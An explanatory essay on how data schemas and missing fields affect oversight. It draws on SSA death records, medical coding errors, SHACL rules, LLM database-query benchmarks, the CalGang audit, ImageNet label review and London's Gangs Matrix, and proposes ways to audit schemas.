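A good question on a form makes people look for things they would otherwise miss. If the tax office's form had included a question about children on site, the surveyor would have had to check for them at each of the city's 6,000 buildings. A free-text report with no mention of a nursery could mean that there isn't one or that the surveyor never went upstairs, whereas a dated entry of "none" means that somebody at least claims to have checked.

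Fields also let software compare one entry with another, and many errors come to light that way.

### Pregnant men and missing deaths

England's family doctors record diagnoses and events as codes from a standard list. Curtis (2026), in *Pregnancy-Related Clinical Codes in Unlikely Populations in Primary Care*, searched the records of 47 million adults for the codes that officials used to identify pregnancies during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Between 0.1 and 0.4 in every 1,000 men, or roughly 4,000 men, had a recent pregnancy code, as did some women over 70.

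In one of the two main software systems, the most common of these codes was "knee presentation", which means a baby is coming out knee first. The label doesn't mention a fetus, and Curtis suspects that some practices had added it to their templates for patients with knee trouble.

A doctor who read "knee presentation" in a 75-year-old man's notes would think of a sore knee, so the coding created this error. Coding also made the error easy to find, because a short query could compare the code with each patient's sex and age. But the query finds only impossible combinations, so it would miss the same error in the record of a 30-year-old woman with a sore knee, which would look like an ordinary pregnancy.

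An empty field can contradict other entries too. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a master file of everyone with a Social Security number. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) counted 18.9 million people in the file who were born in 1920 or earlier and had no recorded death. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 living Americans were aged 100 or over. For about 1.7 million of the 18.9 million, the SSA had recorded the death under the person's second Social Security number.

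### A rule for 14 Mill Lane

Programmers can write such comparisons as rules that run automatically. One language for this is SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for checking knowledge graphs.

Take the stale childcare entry from earlier, the "none" from 2018, and suppose that the city has since linked the licensing office's data, in which the nursery's licence dates from 2020. This rule would flag the building:

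```
ex:BuildingShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Building ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:nurseryLicenceYear ;
    sh:lessThanOrEquals ex:childcareCheckedYear
  ] .
```

The second line applies the rule to every building. The rest requires the year of a nursery licence to be no later than the year somebody last checked the childcare field. At Mill Lane, the licence is from 2020 and the last check was in 2018, so the software reports a problem. The nursery may have closed since, but the reviewer now has a reason to phone.

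| Licence year | Childcare last checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2018 | Flagged |
| 2020 | 2022 | Passes |
| 2020 | "recently" | Flagged, because the software can't compare the two |
| 2020 | Empty | Passes |
| Empty | 2018 | Passes |

The last two results are easy to overlook. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), the draft of the next version, defines this test over pairs of values, so nothing is tested if either value is missing. The city could add `sh:minCount 1` to make the year of the last check compulsory, but it can't require every building to have a nursery licence. If entity resolution fails to match "Old Mill Works, rear entrance" to the right building, the out-of-date "none" will still pass.

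SHACL also lets a designer "close" a shape, so that the software reports any property that isn't on the designer's list. If a surveyor's app then sent an unlisted entry about a nursery, the software would report an error. This helps if someone reads the errors and asks why surveyors keep sending that entry. If the import program discards whatever fails the check, the city loses the fact again.

No such rule would have helped with the city's original records, which had no childcare field to check.

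### Where a value came from, and when

The Mill Lane rule needs licensing data and tax data in the same graph, because SHACL checks one graph at a time. Chiem Dao and Debruyne (2025), in *From RDF Graph Validation to RDF Dataset Validation with SHACL-DS*, point out that merging the sources before validation discards the record of where each statement came from. A reviewer needs that record to know which office to call about a flagged building.

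With full provenance, the "use" entry for 14 Mill Lane might read "industrial, entered in 2022 by a tax office clerk, from a surveyor's report, to set the tax rate". The reviewer can then ask to see the report. The stated purpose is probably the most useful detail for this building, because it lets the reviewer ask whether a category chosen for tax purposes is any guide to fire risk.

The date shows only when somebody last answered the question behind the field, which was what tax rate to charge. It could therefore mislead a reviewer, who may assume that an entry from 2022 accounts for the nursery because the nursery opened in 2020. Storing the observation date separately from the entry date also helps. Otherwise, a 2018 observation that a clerk copies into a new system in 2026 will look eight years newer than it is.

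Provenance can also show whether two entries that agree are independent, which the reviewers before the Belgrade strike could not tell. *Towards a Cyber Information Ontology* (Limbaugh, Jensen and Beverley) proposes terms for acts of copying information and for the resulting groups of copies. Software that used these terms could show a reviewer that two of three reports are copies of the third.

People still have to fill these fields in. The SSA found 12,504 mistakes among the roughly 5.6 million deaths it recorded in 2025. Staff who corrected the records of living people listed as dead did not always document why they removed the death, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). A later reviewer of such a record would see that it changed from dead to alive but could not check why.

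### Do ontologies make language models more accurate?

A reviewer who queries a database through a language model can get a wrong answer that looks right. Ontologies seem to make this less common, although companies that sell them produced much of the evidence.

The best-known early test is by Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. They put 43 questions about an insurance database to GPT-4. It got 16.7% right when it wrote SQL from the table definitions, and 54.2% when it queried the same data through an ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with SQL. All three researchers worked for data.world, whose platform ran the test. The ontology's builders had already mapped it to the tables, which spared the model some of the hardest work. In a 2024 follow-up, *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question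 Answering*, software used the ontology to check and repair the model's queries. This raised accuracy to 72%, and another 8% of answers were "I don't know".

Newer models have closed much of the gap between direct SQL and a *semantic layer*, a set of business definitions that sits between the user and the tables. Ganz and Perigaud (*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, 2026) reran 11 of the questions for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. Direct SQL improved from 32.7% in 2023 to 64.5%, and the semantic layer from 60.5% to 72.7%.

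The layer's failures are more relevant to oversight than its average score. It answered every question within its scope correctly and scored zero on the others, because it couldn't express the joins they needed. When it failed, the user got an error message, whereas direct SQL tended to return a plausible wrong number. A reviewer who sees an error message at least knows that the question falls outside what somebody modelled. When Ganz and Perigaud extended the layer to cover all 11 questions, it scored 98% to 100%, compared with 84% to 90% for direct SQL on the same improved data.

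An academic paper, *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (Fitch and Kurtz, 2026), reports a similar advantage. Fitch and Kurtz generated a standard database automatically from an ontology of brain scans, so both held the same data. The best model answered all 21 questions correctly through the ontology, but only 57% through SQL. Removing the ontology's written comments cut its score by 19 points. The test is small, though, and Fitch and Kurtz refined the ontology and the questions together.

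Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, then tested the method on public data. On one collection, it answered 98 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 86 for the best published system. On a set of 1,000 questions about computer science publications, it scored 57.6% with the original questions and answer key, and 89.9% after Fitch rewrote the questions and repaired the key.

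In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) tried to find out why context layers help. The questions were about card payments, and most of the hard ones concerned fees. In the fee table, a null means a rule applies to every value, so the average fee for a €50 credit transaction must include both the rules marked "credit" and those left blank. The right answer was 0.352294. A model that dropped the blanks got 0.353053, which would be unlikely to make a reviewer suspicious.

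Each model worked under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of hard questions it got right.

| Model | Table definitions only | Lookup tools with blank definitions | Whole manual in the prompt | Lookup tools with written definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6 | 22.6 | 42.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 68.4 |
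| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 77.4 |

Ye appears to maintain the software under test, but the blank version is a good control because it has the same tools and instructions. Most of the improvement came from the written definitions. The ontology describes fees well but apparently doesn't help much with anything else. On the few dozen hard questions that weren't about fees, the definitions gave no detectable advantage, and GPT-5.6 did best without any.

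Some databases may not need a separate layer. In *The 7-Table Fallacy*, axiussdc describes a test in which models scored 94% to 95% on a public benchmark using only well-named tables, but argues that company databases are rarely so tidy. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) reports a perfect score on the 11 insurance questions from software that works out the definitions automatically. This is also a vendor's result. None of these studies tested whether reviewers noticed more.

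### One vocabulary for many agencies

If definitions help one database, sharing them across databases may help too. Suppose 20 agencies want to combine their data. If each pair writes its own translation, they need 190, and any one could match "facility" in one system to the wrong thing in another. With a common vocabulary, each agency writes one translation, 20 in all. Contradictions also become easier to find, because software can detect that two agencies disagree about a building only if their categories are known to be the same.

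In early 2024, senior data officials in the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies adopted Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontologies as their baseline standards. Gambini (2024) reported the decision for the University at Buffalo, where Basic Formal Ontology's lead author works. Basic Formal Ontology defines only very general categories, such as material objects and processes. The Common Core Ontologies extend it with terms that many fields need, and specialists then add their own. Slides from GSAW (2024), a conference on spacecraft ground systems, show extensions for sensors, spacecraft and undersea warfare. CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data* traces the decision to a joint working group that the defense and intelligence communities set up in April 2023. CUBRC develops the Common Core Ontologies, so it is not a neutral source.

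Everyone who uses a shared ontology may also share its omissions. If the childcare office had adopted the tax office's list, a reviewer could not have spotted the gap by comparing the two lists.

Suppose three agencies each draw up their own schema, and each schema has a 70% chance of including a place for some important fact. If the chances are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one schema includes it. If the agencies pool their experts and agree on one schema, the chance might rise to 85% for each agency, but then either all three have a place for the fact or none does. The shared schema is better for a reviewer who sees only one agency's records, while separate schemas are better if reviewers actually look at the other agencies' records.

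Ye's experiment suggests how far a single shared mistake can spread. Under one of the written definitions, an empty list, like a null, means "applies to everything". When Ye reversed that clause in a version that computes the answers automatically, 87 of 97 answers changed. If several agencies relied on the same faulty clause, their answers would agree, and a cross-check between them would not reveal the error.

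This objection is weaker against Basic Formal Ontology itself, which is so general that it excludes very little. It can describe a building, a nursery's activities and where they take place. The risk is greater in the more detailed layers, where someone defines the types of facility. Agencies can reduce the risk by sharing the general terms and keeping their own extensions, as the design allows, as long as nobody removes the local fields when the data is combined.

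### Letting the model read the documents

The city might not need a nursery field if a language model can read every surveyor's report. Staff could ask the model to list anything in each report that affects fire safety and is missing from the record. A current model would very probably find the nursery at 14 Mill Lane, since the report is two pages long and describes the nursery plainly. Like a site visit, this check doesn't depend on anyone having thought of nurseries in advance.

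Researchers have measured this ability less than one might expect, partly because of how they build their tests. In *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024), a model that extracted facts without a fixed schema scored lower because it found more kinds of fact than the answer key covered. When an answer key is built on a schema, researchers can't use it to credit a model for finding real facts that the schema leaves out, or to distinguish those facts from invented ones.

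Ye's results are a reason for some caution about long documents. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better on hard questions with the whole manual in the prompt than with no manual. On questions that needed six rules about fees, the models' queries included all six 3% to 9% of the time with the manual in the prompt, and 39% to 98% of the time when the models could look up the definitions. The comparison is a little unfair because the manual left some of those rules ambiguous. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* also warns that relevant evidence gets lost in long prompts. Still, finding a mention of a nursery in two pages is much easier than turning a manual into a correct query.

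Reading also introduces errors. A model might list a nursery that the surveyor described as closed, or one in the building next door. Its answers may vary from one run to the next. Ye ran nearly the same test twice on GLM-5.3 Flash, with the randomness setting at zero. Overall accuracy was similar, at 58% and 60%, but the answers to 94 of the 401 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Those questions were difficult, and answers should vary less in simple reading. Even so, a city that compared this year's list of nurseries with last year's would partly be measuring changes in the model's behaviour.

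Counting the buildings that have a nursery is harder still. Somebody has to decide whether a childminder with four toddlers qualifies, and the city creates a field when that decision is applied to all 6,000 reports.

The city could use both methods. A model could read a few hundred reports and list the facts that the records leave out, with page numbers. Staff could then turn the important ones into fields and have surveyors ask about them at every building, including those whose old reports don't mention them. It would make sense to keep the original reports too, because converting them into a knowledge graph loses facts.

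### What more fields cost

If checking one building for children takes five minutes, checking all 6,000 will take the city 500 hours. Forty such questions would take 20,000 hours. Busy people tend to take shortcuts, and the templates for knee patients were presumably meant to save doctors time. English practices used the "knee presentation" code 4,290 times in 2020–21 and 9,350 times in 2024–25.

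Recording more detail can also put privacy at risk. A list of every building with young children in it, and the hours they are there, would be useful to a fire inspector but also to someone who wanted to harm the children. The safety agency could collect less, for example only whether a building has occupants who would need help to get out. Privacy rules can also make the data harder to check. The system that Curtis used returns one row per patient, so the study counted only each person's latest pregnancy-related code.

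More fields also allow more rules, and more rules produce more alerts. Suppose the city's rules flag 600 buildings, of which 30 have a real problem. A reviewer who has to dismiss 19 false alarms for every real one will soon start dismissing alerts without looking. SHACL lets designers assign each rule a severity, which helps if they don't mark everything as urgent. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data that covered many targets.

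Organisations may also decide that an alert isn't worth fixing. Auditors first told the SSA about its missing deaths in 2015. The agency estimated that marking the records as presumed dead would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, and saw little benefit because almost none of these people were receiving payments. It also shares its list of deaths widely, and worried about exposing the personal details of anyone who turned out to be alive. The auditors replied that other organisations use the list to detect fraud. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015) describes a man who opened bank accounts with several Social Security numbers, two of which belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893. In 2023 the agency again disagreed with the auditors' recommendations.

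The empty fields caused a different problem in 2025, when claims spread that millions of dead people were collecting benefits. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) explains that the figures represented people with no recorded date of death. The numbers seemed to come from the master file, which covers far more people than the payment rolls, according to a New York Times article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2025). People had read a blank death field as "alive and receiving money". The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, later said it had marked everyone listed as 120 or older as dead, except in complex cases, such as people with two or more birth dates on file, according to NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records*.

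A permitted value such as "presumed dead, date unknown" would have made the file much harder to misread. The SSA didn't need to presume death for about 2.5 million of the people in the 2023 audit, because it had already recorded their deaths elsewhere in its files.

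## How could a schema be audited, and what would an audit find?

Most data audits are *entry audits*, in which the auditor compares records with the evidence behind them. The auditors who counted Social Security's missing deaths, for example, looked for people whose date of death was probably missing by mistake, and mostly did not examine whether the field offered the right choices. In a *schema audit*, the auditor checks whether the schema can hold the facts that matter to a decision.

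The record for 14 Mill Lane would pass an audit of its entries, since "industrial" is correct under the tax rules. A schema auditor would start with the city's decision about where to send fire inspectors and ask which facts about a building would change that decision.

### An entry audit in California

Police forces across California share a database of suspected gang members called CalGang, which held more than 150,000 people in late 2015. To list someone as a gang member, an officer generally had to enter at least two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos or being seen with known members. For *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the California State Auditor picked 25 people listed by each of four agencies and looked for documents supporting 563 of the criteria entered for them.

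The auditors found no adequate support for 131 of the entries and concluded that 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database. Officers had listed one man partly because he supposedly admitted gang membership when booked into jail. The jail's file showed he had denied it and asked to live with the general population.

| Criterion | Entries checked | Unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
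| Identified by a reliable informant | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Arrested for offences consistent with gang activity | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 | 29% |
| Admitted being a gang member | 136 | 31 | 23% |
| Known to have gang tattoos | 104 | 16 | 15% |
| Interview in custody | 35 | 3 | 9% |

The two worst criteria are ones that people could stretch. Carelessness alone would probably have spread the errors more evenly across the criteria. CalGang's managers had never specified which offences were "consistent with gang activity", so the auditors had to use a list from the state's Penal Code. The regional administrator in Sonoma argued that possessing ammunition counts as a gang crime when a gang member does it, which assumes what the criterion is supposed to establish. In Los Angeles, an administrator told the auditors that the "reliable source" was the officer making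 the entry.

The pattern is only a clue, because eleven entries is a small number and the auditors were more lenient about some criteria than others. For example, they accepted an officer's word that a tattoo was gang-related as long as the file mentioned a tattoo. But anyone auditing entries can sort the errors by field and value with little extra work, and a value with an unusually high error rate may be badly defined.

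The auditors also found a fault in the schema itself. Each person's record had a date for deletion, but gangs had no such date, so people could stay linked to a gang long after anyone had recorded it doing anything. Los Angeles had added nothing since 2008 to one gang's history that showed a pattern of crime. (It later produced some arrests that it had failed to enter.)

The entries were so unreliable that the auditors did not test whether the data was complete. The schema's ten criteria all count towards gang membership. The lack of any that count against it seems, from the list, to be the schema's most serious gap, but the auditors did not discuss it. The man's denial in jail was good evidence, but an officer who read it had no criterion to enter it under.

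### Writing down the reviewer's questions

A method for building ontologies also suits schema audits well. In 1995, Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox proposed starting with *competency questions*, which an ontology must be able to answer to do its job. The University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* sets out their steps. The builder describes some scenarios, writes the questions in ordinary language, defines the terms in formal logic, restates the questions using only those terms, and then adds rules that fix what the terms mean. Grüninger and Fox used the questions to decide what a new ontology should cover, but an auditor can also check whether an existing one can answer them.

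| Reviewer's question | What the schema needs | What the tax record has |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside, and at what hours? | Occupants and times | Nothing |
| Could all of them get out without help? | Age or mobility of occupants | Nothing |
| What could start or feed a fire? | Activities and materials | "Industrial" |
| When did an inspector last visit? | A date | 2019 |

Restating a question formally makes the gaps hard to miss. The second question asks whether some x is an occupant, is in building b, and needs help to leave:

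∃x (Occupant(x) ∧ In(x, b) ∧ NeedsHelp(x)).

The tax schema has a term for the building but for nothing else in that line, so the auditor cannot write the query. This part of the audit requires only the list of fields and permitted values, not the data itself, and a small team could finish it in a few days.

The third question is trickier because the record seems to answer it. An auditor can test such answers by asking a fire officer to describe pairs of buildings that should be treated differently, and then filling in the form for each building. If the two forms come out the same, as they would for a joinery with spray booths and a shed full of bricks, the schema has merged cases that the agency needs to separate.

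In *The Question Is the Contract*, Talisman proposes a similar use of competency questions for systems that AI agents query. Talisman argues that because each question has a known correct answer, a team can use the questions as an acceptance test and rerun it whenever the system changes. If an agent's builder removed a property to shorten the input, the agent would fail a question it had previously answered correctly.

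However, the correct answers have to come from outside the database. If the city compiles the expected list of nurseries from its tax records, that list will be empty, and an agent that reports none will pass.

Competency questions also catch only the gaps somebody has thought to ask about. Staff at the tax office would write questions about floor area and tax rates, and the tax schema would cover them all. Firefighters would write questions that are better at finding gaps, and so would anyone who had read the reports on past fires or the complaints and appeals the agency has received, since these show which facts turned out to matter.

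### What ontology checkers can and can't detect

Other methods check an ontology for internal faults. Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty developed *OntoClean*, in which an analyst labels each category with a few properties from philosophy, such as *rigidity*. A category is rigid if its members cannot leave it without ceasing to exist, as with "person", and anti-rigid if all of them could, as with "customer". OntoClean forbids placing a rigid category beneath an anti-rigid one. An ontology that made every person a kind of customer would fail, because a person can exist without being a customer.

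OntoClean would detect no error at Mill Lane, but to label the categories, the analyst would have to ask whether an industrial building could stop being industrial. It could, which suggests that "use" needs a date and perhaps more than one value. OntoClean is good at exposing confusion among the categories an ontology already has, but it wouldn't reveal that the ontology has no category for children.

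OOPS! (OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner), a program by María Poveda-Villalón and colleagues, searches an ontology for common mistakes, such as terms without a description or terms that connect to nothing else. Its catalogue of pitfalls includes "missing domain information", which is the problem with the tax schema. This is one of the few pitfalls the program cannot detect automatically, because detecting it requires knowledge of what the city contains. The catalogue also lists catch-all categories as a pitfall. Avoiding them is reasonable for keeping a hierarchy tidy, but an overseer may want an "other" category because it shows where the odd cases are.

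*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), by Simon Razniewski and colleagues, surveys a third line of research, which deals with missing data in knowledge graphs. A *completeness assertion* states that the data contains everything of some kind, such as every nursery the city licensed by 1 March. Software can then safely apply the closed-world assumption to that part of the data. A *cardinality assertion* states how many of something there are. The survey also covers *relative recall*, a more limited measure for cases where nobody knows how much of the real world the data should contain.

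Completeness assertions apply to lists that already exist, so they can't reveal a field nobody created. Cardinality assertions can help reveal such a gap. If the surveyor had to enter the number of occupiers at Mill Lane, the record would show "2" next to a description of only one business. A reviewer would then know there was a second occupier and have a reason to find out who it was, even if the schema's designers had never thought of nurseries.

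### Reading a sample of the source documents

Surveyors, doctors and police officers write down things that their forms have no field for, so their original documents can reveal gaps that a list of questions would miss. Suppose the auditors pick 300 survey reports at random. One auditor reads each report without looking at the building record, and lists whatever might matter in a fire. (Consumer researchers found that people notice missing facts better when they think about their criteria first.) For Mill Lane, the list would include the spray booths, the 24 children, the nursery's hours and its separate entrance. A colleague then looks for a place in the schema for each item. Anything without a place goes to a fire officer, who decides whether it would have changed the decision about the building.

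Let p be the share of all cases that turn on a fact the schema cannot hold. The probability that a random sample of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one such case. If p is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 26%.

| Share of cases affected | 300 documents | 1,000 documents | 3,000 documents |
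|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Finding nothing in 300 reports suggests that the true share is probably below 1%, but in a city with 6,000 buildings, 1% is 60 buildings. A fault that affects one building in a thousand and could kill 24 children is worth finding, and a random sample would need many more than 300 reports to be likely to include it.

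The size of the database hardly affects these figures. CalGang's managers had arranged for 11 regional administrators to check 30 records each per year, and the California State Auditor called the total of 330 inadequate for a database of over 150,000. But a truly random sample of 330 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one record with a problem that affects 1% of records, whether the database held 15,000 records or 15 million. A sample of 30 from one region gives much less information about that region, but if 13% of the people there lacked support, as in the auditors' own sample, it would still include at least one of them about 98% of the time.

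The more serious weakness was that the administrators audited their own records and reported the results aloud at meetings, and nobody verified those results. In Sonoma, the sergeant responsible for the audits also entered about 95% of his agency's records.

The table's figures hold only if the source document contains the decisive fact and the reader recognises it. Suppose surveyors mention such a fact half the time, and auditors recognise it half the time when they do. Auditors would then notice a problem that affects 1% of cases in only 0.25% of all cases, and the chance of finding it in a sample of 300 would fall from 95% to 53%. Paying for more reports would not help an auditor who doesn't know that varnish fumes burn to list the spray booths.

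At six minutes each, reading 300 reports takes 30 hours and reading 3,000 takes 300 hours. A language model could list the facts that have no place in the schema for all 6,000 reports with much less human time. The auditors should then read a random sample of the reports in which the model found nothing, to learn what it misses.

### Blanks, "other" and old dates

The database contains some evidence of what its schema lacks. An auditor can pull out every "other" entry and every comment, and count the ones that recur. If 90 clerks have typed some version of "shop below, flats above", the menu needs a value for it. The tax office's menu has no "other", so the clerk at Mill Lane left no such evidence. If an AI agent made the entries, the auditor would read its explanations under "other, explain" and any stored reasoning that mentions that no option fitted.

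Free-text entries can also show where a menu would have worked better. California's auditors found more than 100 versions of "Los Angeles" in CalGang's city field, including "Los Angeleses". A search for people in Los Angeles would have missed anyone whose entry used a spelling the searcher hadn't thought of.

Blank fields need a different check. For each important field, the auditor takes perhaps 30 blanks and finds out why each one is blank, by asking the clerk or looking up when the field was created. In the data accompanying the California Department of Justice's annual report on CalGang for 2025, for example, "Unreported" means that the police left a field blank. But in the column that counts people who asked whether they were in the database, it can mean that the person who wrote in didn't give their age or gender. The department's notes explain both meanings, which is more explanation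 than most databases come with. An agent that read the spreadsheet without the notes would treat the two meanings as the same.

Dates are easier to check automatically. In 2016 the state's auditors found 42 people in CalGang who were apparently less than a year old when the police entered them, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members. Another person had an entry dated in the year 9992, which set the deletion date to 9997. Somebody mistyped these dates, but the schema allowed it by accepting dates in the future. The software company told the auditors that it had fixed this in 2014.

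Auditors should also look up their sample in neighbouring systems. If they search the childcare licensing office's files for each of the 300 buildings, they can count how often a decisive fact is already recorded elsewhere. They would need to search by map position as well as address, or they would also miss "Old Mill Works, rear entrance". CalGang still has a problem linking records. According to the California Department of Justice, two agencies in different regions can each enter the same person, and that person is then counted twice in the annual figures.

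### Planting omissions

An auditor has to test reviewers to find out whether they notice missing information. The auditor could choose 20 buildings whose records leave out a fact known to be decisive, mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work, and count how often reviewers ask for more information before approving the rank. Someone should inspect those 20 buildings whatever the reviewers decide.

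The count alone would mean very little, because a reviewer who queries 60% of everything will "catch" 60% of the omissions. The auditor therefore needs to pair each planted building with an ordinary one that has a nearly identical record. If a reviewer queries 12 of the 20 planted buildings and 11 of the 20 ordinary ones, the omissions made almost no difference to what the reviewer queried.

Since the paired records look alike, the test measures whether reviewers go outside the record, for instance by opening the surveyor's report or phoning the occupier. The results are useful for comparing screens, such as one with a link to the report and one without, but it would be unfair to use them to discipline anyone.

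The same idea works on an AI agent. The auditor hides a field that the agent needs and checks whether it reports the gap. *PremiseSQL* did this by hiding parts of a database schema. The agent's builders could run this test before release. But the test shows how the agent behaves when an existing field is removed, and a field that nobody ever created may leave fewer hints.

### Going through the labels in ImageNet

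ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers used to train image-recognition software. Its builders checked the entries carefully by showing paid workers a label, its definition and a set of photographs, and having them click on the ones that matched. This check can show whether a picture fits its label, but not whether anyone should use the label.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examined the labels themselves. The collection's 2,832 categories of person came from WordNet, a database of English words dating from the last century. In 2009 the builders had removed categories whose definitions were marked as offensive or derogatory, but many other offensive ones remained. For the 2019 study, twelve graduate students reviewed the whole list and flagged 1,593 categories, including slurs and labels that could cause offence if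 software applied them wrongly, such as those for religion or sexual orientation.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether anyone could recognise the remaining 1,239 categories in a photograph. A picture does not show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist. The team judged only 158 categories to be visual, and argued that the pictures in the others merely reflected the biases of the workers who had chosen them. They planned to remove the 1,593 flagged categories, which contained about 600,000 images, and recommended that researchers use only the 158 to train software on images of people.

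This is the clearest precedent for auditing categories, though all twelve students came from one university department. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they were preparing a way for the public to report more labels.

A more basic limitation is that the method can't find missing fields, because the students reviewed an existing list of categories and could only find ones to remove. The smaller set of 1,000 categories that most researchers used had only three kinds of person: scuba diver, baseball player and bridegroom. Someone could approve all three as inoffensive and easy to photograph without noticing that the set had no category for brides.

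### One rating for victims and offenders

London's Metropolitan Police built the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify and rank gang members. Each person on it got a red, amber or green rating. The force said the colour denoted "the level of risk (victim) or harm (offenders)" a person presented. An amber rating could therefore describe either a teenager who had stabbed someone or one who was at risk of being stabbed.

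The police shared the information with housing associations, job centres and councils, which might want to do opposite things for those two teenagers. ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix* lists eviction and benefit sanctions among the measures used against people on the Matrix, and reports that recipients did not always know how to interpret the data. The Matrix separately identified gang members who were repeat victims, so a trained officer could probably tell more from it than somebody who knew only the colour.

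The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the database in 2018. It concluded in *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* that the database had a valid purpose but that the police were using it unlawfully, partly because it "didn't properly distinguish between victims of crime and offenders". That finding concerned a category, but most of the others concerned how the police handled the records. For example, some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had already removed, and nobody had audited the system effectively for years.

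The remedies also mostly concerned how the police handled the data. The ICO ordered them to erase the informal lists, encrypt the data and assess its impact on privacy. In February 2020 it confirmed that they had complied. By then they had deleted the records of 374 people, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*. The single rating seems to have survived, since four years later the police still described it in the same way on the web page that announced the end of the Matrix.

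A second review, by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), got closer to a schema audit. The reviewers analysed who was on the Matrix and also interviewed people who used it and people from the communities it affected. They recommended recording new kinds of information, including what help listed people had been offered and whether they had accepted it. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) reports that the police then added disability to the record and began recording offers of support in a four-borough trial. They also re-examined everyone with a green rating and removed 488 people for whom they had no current evidence of a gang link.

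These changes did not settle whether "gang member" was a sensible category. In 2022, two years after the ICO signed off, the police faced a legal challenge from the human rights group Liberty. They removed more than 1,100 people from the matrix and promised a complete redesign, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*.

The Metropolitan Police ended the Gangs Violence Matrix in February 2024 and now use the Violence Harm Assessment. Jacques (2024), in *MPS to decommission Gangs Violence Matrix*, reports that the police had consulted the public and heard that people were more worried about violence in general than about street gangs. The replacement scores people on offences and limits how long they stay listed. But Ffrench and Whitfield, writing for the Legal Action Group, note that 67% of the people on it are Black and that the police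 have not been able to explain why. A better-defined category can still depend on biased data, such as records of whom the police chose to stop.

### What could defeat an audit

Auditors may think in the same categories as the designers. A city that asks its own data team to audit the tax schema will probably get a report on data quality. In London, users of the Matrix and people in affected communities contributed to the proposal for new fields, and the public questioned the "gang" category. The easiest remedy is to have outsiders write the competency questions before they see the schema. A firefighter, a nursery manager and someone who uses a wheelchair would write quite different lists. They could all still miss something, which is a good reason to also send auditors to a few dozen randomly chosen buildings.

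Site visits also help when the source document leaves out the same fact as the record. If the surveyor never went upstairs, reading the report more carefully won't reveal the nursery. Visits take longer than reading, so the city could check fewer buildings this way. Thirty visits would include at least one affected building 79% of the time if 5% of buildings were affected, but only 26% of the time if 1% were.

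Sometimes the documents no longer exist. The sergeant in Sonoma destroyed the summaries that other agencies sent to justify listing a gang, so the state's auditors could not check any of the four Sonoma gangs they had chosen. The London police announced that they would destroy the Matrix's data a year after they stopped using it. Deleting the data protects the people listed, but then nobody can find out what the records left out. An auditor could keep a small, anonymised sample of documents alongside the matching records, though anonymising a police file well is difficult.

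Secrecy is less of an obstacle to auditing a schema than to auditing the records, because a list of fields and permitted values contains no personal details. An agency could publish the list and let outsiders check whether it could answer their questions. Intelligence agencies would object that the fields reveal what they can collect, and they would sometimes be right. Auditors with security clearances can still examine the schema in those cases, as the GAO did when it reviewed the replacement for the Pentagon's facilities database.

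Agencies can also ignore the results. Three of the four agencies in the CalGang audit accepted the recommendations, but Sonoma rejected the findings and said that following the recommendations would force it to give up its role as a regional administrator. But the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations* explains that an agency that has not carried out a recommendation after a year must tell the auditor and the legislature why it hasn't, or when it will.

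A 2017 law put the state's Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, and regulations followed in October 2020. They set requirements for listing a gang, a retention period for gangs, and a minimum age of 13 for the people listed. Agencies must now pass annual audits of their gang entries as well as their records on people. The 2025 report lists 20 failures among people's records and 117 among gangs, some only because an agency had left the system. When a gang fails to meet the requirements, its members must also be removed from the database, so checking the category can correct many records at once.

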